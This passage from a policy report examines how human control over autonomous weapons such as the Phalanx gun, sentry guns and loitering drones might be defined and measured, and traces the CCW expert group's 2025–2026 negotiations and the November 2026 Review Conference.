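The tests come closest to giving the same result for the sentry gun. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths and someone who cares about dignity can both reject it. They would disagree if the gun became much better than guards at recognising surrender, and no trial of the gun could settle that disagreement. The comparative test would then favour the gun, but Heyns would still forbid it, because he thinks it matters who makes the decision as well as how many people die.

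Article 36 disagrees with Bode and Watts about when a person has to exercise judgement over the ship's gun. Article 36 accepts judgement at activation if the attack is limited enough, while Bode and Watts want the operator to be able to question each choice. Someone who accepts the argument about late information will side with Article 36 on the gun and with Bode and Watts on most aircraft.

The tests give different results for the base gun because some concern only the target and others concern everyone affected. The gun does well on target selection, since it is very unlikely to mistake a helicopter for a mortar shell. But some of its rounds will fail to self-destruct and will fall where people live. Under the ICRC's restrictions, the houses would be a reason not to use automatic mode there at all. The comparative test would allow it if the mortar shells would otherwise kill more people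 than the falling rounds.

As long as the drone follows the truck its operator marked, it isn't an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, so the proposed rules don't cover it, even after 20 minutes without contact. The rules do cover the ship's gun, although a captain in mid-ocean can predict what the gun will hit far better than the drone's operator can predict who will be standing beside the truck. Drawing the line there assumes that choosing the target is the decision that matters most. If the test were predictability, the drone's long flight would be the greater problem. Bode and Watts (2023) argue that loitering munitions, a related class of weapon, have already set troubling precedents for human control in recent wars.

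The drone might also come under the ICRC's restrictions by accident, if it loses sight of the truck and attacks a similar one. Those restrictions include limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, and a pickup truck is hard to describe that way.

### Turning "predictable" and "timely" into numbers

Civil aviation has turned a vague phrase into a numerical threshold. Regulators require that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", which the ICRC explains as not expected during the whole operational life of all aircraft of that type. Official guidance puts the figure at about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure to demonstrate this with 95% confidence, so they instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

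Armed forces could use this method to set a limit on malfunctions. But when a gun shoots at a helicopter that happens to match its target profile, no part has failed, so the method would not count the mistake. The ICRC wants standards for weapons to be at least as strict as civilian ones, but recognises that it is hard to say what level would be enough. It asks whether software that is 94% sure an object is a pedestrian should have to be 99.9% sure, and how anyone could be certain that it had reached that figure.

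A more useful measure of predictability would be the number of innocent objects that a weapon is likely to engage each time someone activates it:

M = r × t × m

Here r is the number of innocent objects that enter the covered area each hour, t is the number of hours the weapon stays on, and m is the share of those objects that match the target profile. The formula fits Article 36's point about area and duration, because a larger area raises r and keeping the weapon on longer raises t.

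Suppose two aircraft an hour pass near a ship during a four-hour watch, and one in 100,000 would match the gun's profile. M is then 0.00008, or one mistaken engagement in 12,500 watches. Now suppose one innocent person a week enters a sentry gun's zone, and every person matches its profile. For a watch of the same length, M is about 0.024, or one mistaken engagement in 42 watches. Far fewer people enter the zone than aircraft pass the ship, but the sentry gun is about 300 times as likely to shoot at someone it shouldn't. A state that set a ceiling of one mistaken engagement in 10,000 watches would allow the ship's gun and forbid the sentry gun.

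Measuring m is the hard part. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 recorded tracks without a false match. A navy could run this test fairly cheaply by replaying civil air traffic through the software. But ordinary traffic contains few damaged jets returning from a raid, so the navy would have to add such cases and estimate how common they are.

To judge whether supervision is "timely", a navy must measure how much time the weapon leaves before it fires and how much time people need to stop it. It could put crews in a simulator, give the system a wrong label and record how many crews cancel the engagement before the gun would have fired. It might call supervision timely if at least 95% of crews succeed. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%, 59 successes in 59 independent trials would demonstrate this with 95% confidence. Because crews who know they are in a test will be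 unusually alert, a fairer trial would insert false tracks into ordinary watches without warning, with the launchers disabled. The navy would also need to count how often crews cancelled correct engagements, because otherwise a crew that cancelled everything would get a perfect score.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons contains no threshold of this kind. Since 1987, according to Bode and Watts, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence system uses lethal force, but nobody has defined what counts as one. Hawley complained that the military could satisfy the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the console. Other major powers have published even less, so a public threshold elsewhere seems unlikely. States may have secret thresholds, since Britain, for example, doesn't publish its weapon reviews or its rules of engagement.

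States have nevertheless agreed on numerical limits for mines, including a rule that no more than one in 1,000 of certain mines may still work after 120 days. An inspector can test that by leaving a batch of mines in a field. A threshold for a gun is harder to check, because the result also depends on local traffic and the settings the crew chooses. There is good reason to keep a gun's minimum target speed secret, because an enemy could exploit it. The case for keeping a ceiling on M secret is weaker, because knowing how many mistakes a navy will tolerate wouldn't help anyone get a missile past its guns.

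## Should existing defensive weapons be exempt from new international rules?

The Phalanx gun has been able to pick a target and fire at it without further orders since 1980. A treaty on every weapon with this ability would cover the Phalanx, along with air defences that dozens of countries rely on, and some of those countries might refuse to join. But if the treaty exempted "defensive" weapons, a manufacturer could avoid the rules by describing a new sentry gun as defensive.

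States have argued about this exemption in the Group of Governmental Experts, which has worked on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2017. The group decides by consensus, so any member state can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 it drafted "elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a working draft known as the rolling text. Delegates called the draft's description of the weapons a "characterisation" rather than a definition so that later negotiators would be free to change it.

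### The case for leaving air defences out

Czechia put the case most clearly on 31 August 2026, at the start of the group's last session. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, it warned against wording that could automatically cover defensive systems that respond to incoming threats under strict time limits. It named air and missile defences and active protection systems for vehicles, and said that such systems protect civilians and infrastructure as well as soldiers. (The UN's transcripts are machine-made and unofficial, so they may have individual words wrong.)

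Singapore gave an example of the danger the next day, when delegates discussed a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It replied that an air defence crew with only seconds to respond couldn't intervene meaningfully. A navy that followed the proposal strictly might have to give up automatic mode and accept that more missiles would hit its ships.

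According to a United Nations transcript, China said the "emerging technologies" in the group's mandate should not include weapons that have existed for a long time or that international law already regulates. The argument from age is weaker than Czechia's, because an old weapon can change. The Phalanx has gained a camera system for use against boats and drones since it entered service, and a software update could add another class of target. An exemption for "existing weapons" would need to specify which versions it covered.

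In the same session, Israel and India wanted the text to cover only weapons "designed to" select and engage targets by themselves. Israel argued that a weapon's design best reflects its intended use, and that the CCW's protocols already define weapons this way. India said it would not insist on the phrase. Israel, India, Russia and the United States wanted the description to mention lethality. Russia's version would have covered only systems that kill people, which would have excluded a Phalanx firing at a missile.

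Ukraine argued that any instrument's effectiveness depends on whether states are ready to accept it. The countries with the most autonomous weapons might not join a treaty that seemed to threaten everyone's air defences.

### The case for a broad definition

Norway replied that describing a weapon places no obligation on its owner. It argued that covering close-in guns in the text would cause no difficulty, because they raise no particular concerns about human judgement and control. France and Chile also separated the description from the prohibitions and restrictions that would follow it. On this view, a broad definition should cause few problems for navies as long as the rules themselves are sensible.

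The weakness of this argument is that nobody has written the final rules yet, so Czechia would have to accept that they covered its air defences before it knew what they would require. Norway also said that negotiators would find it easier to narrow a broad definition later than to widen a narrow one. But in a body that works by consensus, either change needs everyone's agreement, so both sides have a reason to fight over the initial definition.

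Norway's objections to "designed to" are stronger. It called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove" and pointed out that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect, not specifically to kill people. Switzerland added that the phrase would shift attention from what a system can do to what its maker says it is for. For example, DODAAM could describe the Super aEgis II as designed for an operator with a password, although the gun can also fire by itself in another mode.

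A definition that depended on someone's death would be even worse. Norway observed that, under such a definition, nobody could tell whether a weapon was covered until it had fired. Panama asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon attacked a civilian who lost a limb but survived.

"Defensive" is also a poor test on its own, because it covers both Patriot, which killed three allied airmen in 2003, and automatic sentry guns that guard borders. Czechia's wording is more careful because it refers to incoming threats and strict time limits, much like the exemption from senior review in the American directive. It would exempt the Phalanx and a tank's active protection system but probably not a sentry gun, since a person takes several minutes to walk into range. It might still exempt a Patriot that fires automatically at piloted jets.

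An exemption for a type of weapon would also apply wherever its owner used it, whether in the Strait of Hormuz or in mid-ocean. It would make more sense for the new rules to cover these weapons and exempt them only from requirements they can't meet, such as a person being able to veto every shot. Limits on their targets, area and hours of operation would still apply. This would answer Singapore's objection, though Czechia would still need to trust the negotiators to write the exception.

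### From the December text to the September report

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. This description covered a weapon even if a person had set its target parameters, or if its user only wanted to destroy objects. It clearly included the Phalanx. But the text allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so a state could ask for an exemption later.

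The chair's revision of June 2026, which became the draft report of 7 July, added an exclusion. A system would fall outside the description if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway called the new version "a marked step back".

Brazil understood the exclusion to be for fire-and-forget missiles, which have existed for decades and usually fly for a short time. It feared that the wording would also exclude a drone that searches for hours or days after someone sends it to strike a particular target. By the time the drone strikes, the circumstances may have changed completely. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also chose the time and circumstances of the engagement.

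Pakistan and the ICRC worried about the word "group". If "all tanks" counted as a group of targets, a commander could send a weapon to search for tanks over a wide area and claim that people had already determined its targets. Pakistan warned that the description would then cover "very little".

The chair offered a compromise that afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript. He added "with lethal force" for the states that wanted lethality mentioned, and "the moment of engagement" for those that shared Brazil's concern. Israel later welcomed the reference to lethal force. Australia had explained that this phrase would require a weapon to be capable of lethal force, without requiring anyone to die. On that reading, the phrase excludes jammers, even those that choose their own targets.

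On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair stated for the record how he understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, and that it does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function. He noted that the group had considered proposals to add such criteria and had not adopted them. Israel and India therefore did not get the design-based test they had sought.

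He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people responsible for the attack chose themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system is covered. This closes most of the gap that Pakistan and the ICRC identified. He did not mention the moment of engagement, so his statement does much less to settle Brazil's concern.

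The statement is useful evidence of what the text means, but states can still dispute it. Minutes later, Turkey recorded its own understanding that the paragraph was descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. The group then stopped the clock on Friday evening and adopted the report early on Saturday. *The Express Tribune's UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons (2026)*, an AFP report, says 128 countries agreed. UNODA lists the official version as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

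### What the definition covers

The chair's explanation gives fairly clear results for most familiar weapons:

| Weapon and use | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | The crew sets speeds and sectors, but the gun picks the missile |
| Phalanx that a sailor fires at a chosen missile | Probably not | A person has determined the specific target |
| Sentry gun that fires at anyone in its zone | Yes | Its owner has chosen only a category |
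| Sentry gun that cannot fire without an operator | No | It lacks the capability |
| Guided missile fired at one chosen warship | No | A person has determined the specific target |
| Guided missile sent to find any warship in a strait | Yes | The missile chooses within a category |
| Drone that follows one marked truck for 20 minutes | Uncertain | A person chose the truck, but perhaps not the moment of the attack |

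The Phalanx is not exempt, and neither is the Super aEgis II when it fires by itself. Czechia and China would have to rely on the clause that allows for later exclusions.

The definition depends partly on what a weapon can do, but its exclusion for chosen targets depends on how somebody uses it. A sailor can move a Phalanx in or out of the definition by changing its mode. This works reasonably well for rules on using weapons, because the danger also changes with the mode. It would work badly for a rule on selling them, because the seller of a gun with both modes can't know which one the buyer will choose.

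Even the word "select" is unclear. Sari (2026) argues that armed forces select targets in stages, narrowing a pool of candidates by operational and legal criteria, so even a truly autonomous weapon does only part of the selecting. He would put more weight on how the operator and the system divide the work. The crew of a ship with a Phalanx has narrowed the pool to fast objects heading for the ship, and the gun makes the final choice. A weapon sent to destroy "vehicles" does much more of the narrowing itself.

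### Which limits survived

The December text also listed measures that states "should" take to keep weapons under human judgement and control. Several delegations pressed for changes in the final week, and not all of the measures lasted:

| Limit | December 2025 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Types of target, duration and area | Included | Kept in the drafts, probably in the report too |
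| Number of engagements | Included | Missing from the draft debated on 1 September |
| Kind of object | "Military objects" | No restriction to military objectives by nature in that draft |
| Deactivation | In a timely manner, or by self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Kept in the drafts, probably in the report too |
| Changes to the mission by the system itself | No significant change without human intervention | Kept, with "material" in place of "significant" |
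| Manufacture and transfer of weapons that can't comply with the law | States "shall refrain" | Removed on 3 September |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Removed |

The limits on targets, duration and area probably survived. Human Rights Watch did not list them among the cuts, and the chair, presenting the adopted report to a later meeting, said it still specified how people exercise control and judgement. But their wording had become weaker. The ICRC pointed out in the United Nations transcript of 1 September that the limits and the provision on deactivation now used the word "can". A user had to be able to limit the weapon or switch it off, but didn't necessarily have to do so. Bangladesh feared that this wording would make the safeguards optional, while Canada didn't regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations.

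A Phalanx could meet even the December version without much trouble. Its target profile, short range, small magazine and manual override already limit it in most of these ways, and the captain can decide how long to leave it in automatic mode. This supports Norway's argument that an exemption is unnecessary, at least for a ship's gun in open water.

A numerical limit on engagements would be more controversial. If a gun had to stop after three engagements until someone approved more, a faulty setting could cause only three mistakes. But in an attack by ten missiles, the crew would have to renew its approval several times within seconds. The text never set such a number. Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted to restore the reference to the number of engagements, and the ICRC agreed that it gave useful guidance on the scale of an operation.

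The ICRC also asked the group to restore a restriction from an earlier version of the rolling text, which would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles and warships. The December wording, "military objects", was already less precise. Missile defences would have complied with the restriction automatically, so it would have treated them leniently without exempting them.

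The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he said the matter could be raised again in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the report.

The December text required only that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. The June version added references to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates on the last day to keep these terms, but reported afterwards that the final version had removed them, and blamed Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. According to the chair, the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's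 use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement keeps much of the idea of predictability, but not reliability.

### "Good faith human judgement and care"

The United States objected to the phrase "human control". At the group's March 2026 session, it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The United States argued that existing law does not require standards such as "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and that they could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities.

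"Good faith" and "care" describe the state of mind and conduct of the person who decides to use a weapon. "Control" also concerns what that person can make the weapon do. Suppose a captain studies the air traffic, honestly concludes that a gun can safely run in automatic mode for the next four hours, and switches that mode on. He has probably shown good faith and care, even if the gun fires too fast for him to stop it. Whether he has control depends on how well the limits he has set determine what the gun will hit.

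The American phrase suits missile defences, where people make most of the useful judgements beforehand. Its drawback is that an honest and careful captain may still misunderstand his own system. A standard that also requires control gives a navy a stronger reason to fix the system as well as train the captain.

The group ended up with "control and human judgment", which reverses the order of the December text and applies "human" only to judgment. Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" to apply to both terms. Israel preferred the new order because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over a weapon while it operates. Britain said that human action is only one part of control, which can also include technical measures and rules for the people involved.

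The change may matter less than it has seemed in the debate. The ICRC, which wants a binding treaty, told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A ship's gun with a narrow target profile can meet that standard in automatic mode, but meeting it with a sentry gun would be much harder.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

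In its report, the group asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to endorse the elements and decide by consensus what to do next. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 are a majority of the 128 parties, but one objection can block a decision.

Positions had hardly changed when states met to prepare for the conference in September. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It accepted that human control was important but thought each state should choose its own methods. Austria replied that more discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements, and wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Campaigners hoped negotiations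 would finish quickly, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year negotiating mandate.

The conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of the 21st. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", as its president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

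*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the group of experts received a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that there was no immediate mandate to negotiate one, and repeated its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

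The mandate now requires the new group to produce an instrument, but Russia and the United States can still insist that it be voluntary, and the group will face the same dispute over air defences. The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. If states accept that division, a ship's gun would presumably be regulated, and Czechia would have less need for an exemption.

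States that want a treaty have much more support in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2023, 152 states voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons and four voted against. A year later, 166 voted for a resolution setting up further consultations and three voted against. In October 2026, according to the ICRC, 163 states backed a call in the Assembly's First Committee to negotiate an instrument. The resolutions aren't binding, but supporters could use that majority to start negotiations outside the CCW, as the states that banned anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. They could then adopt a treaty without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.
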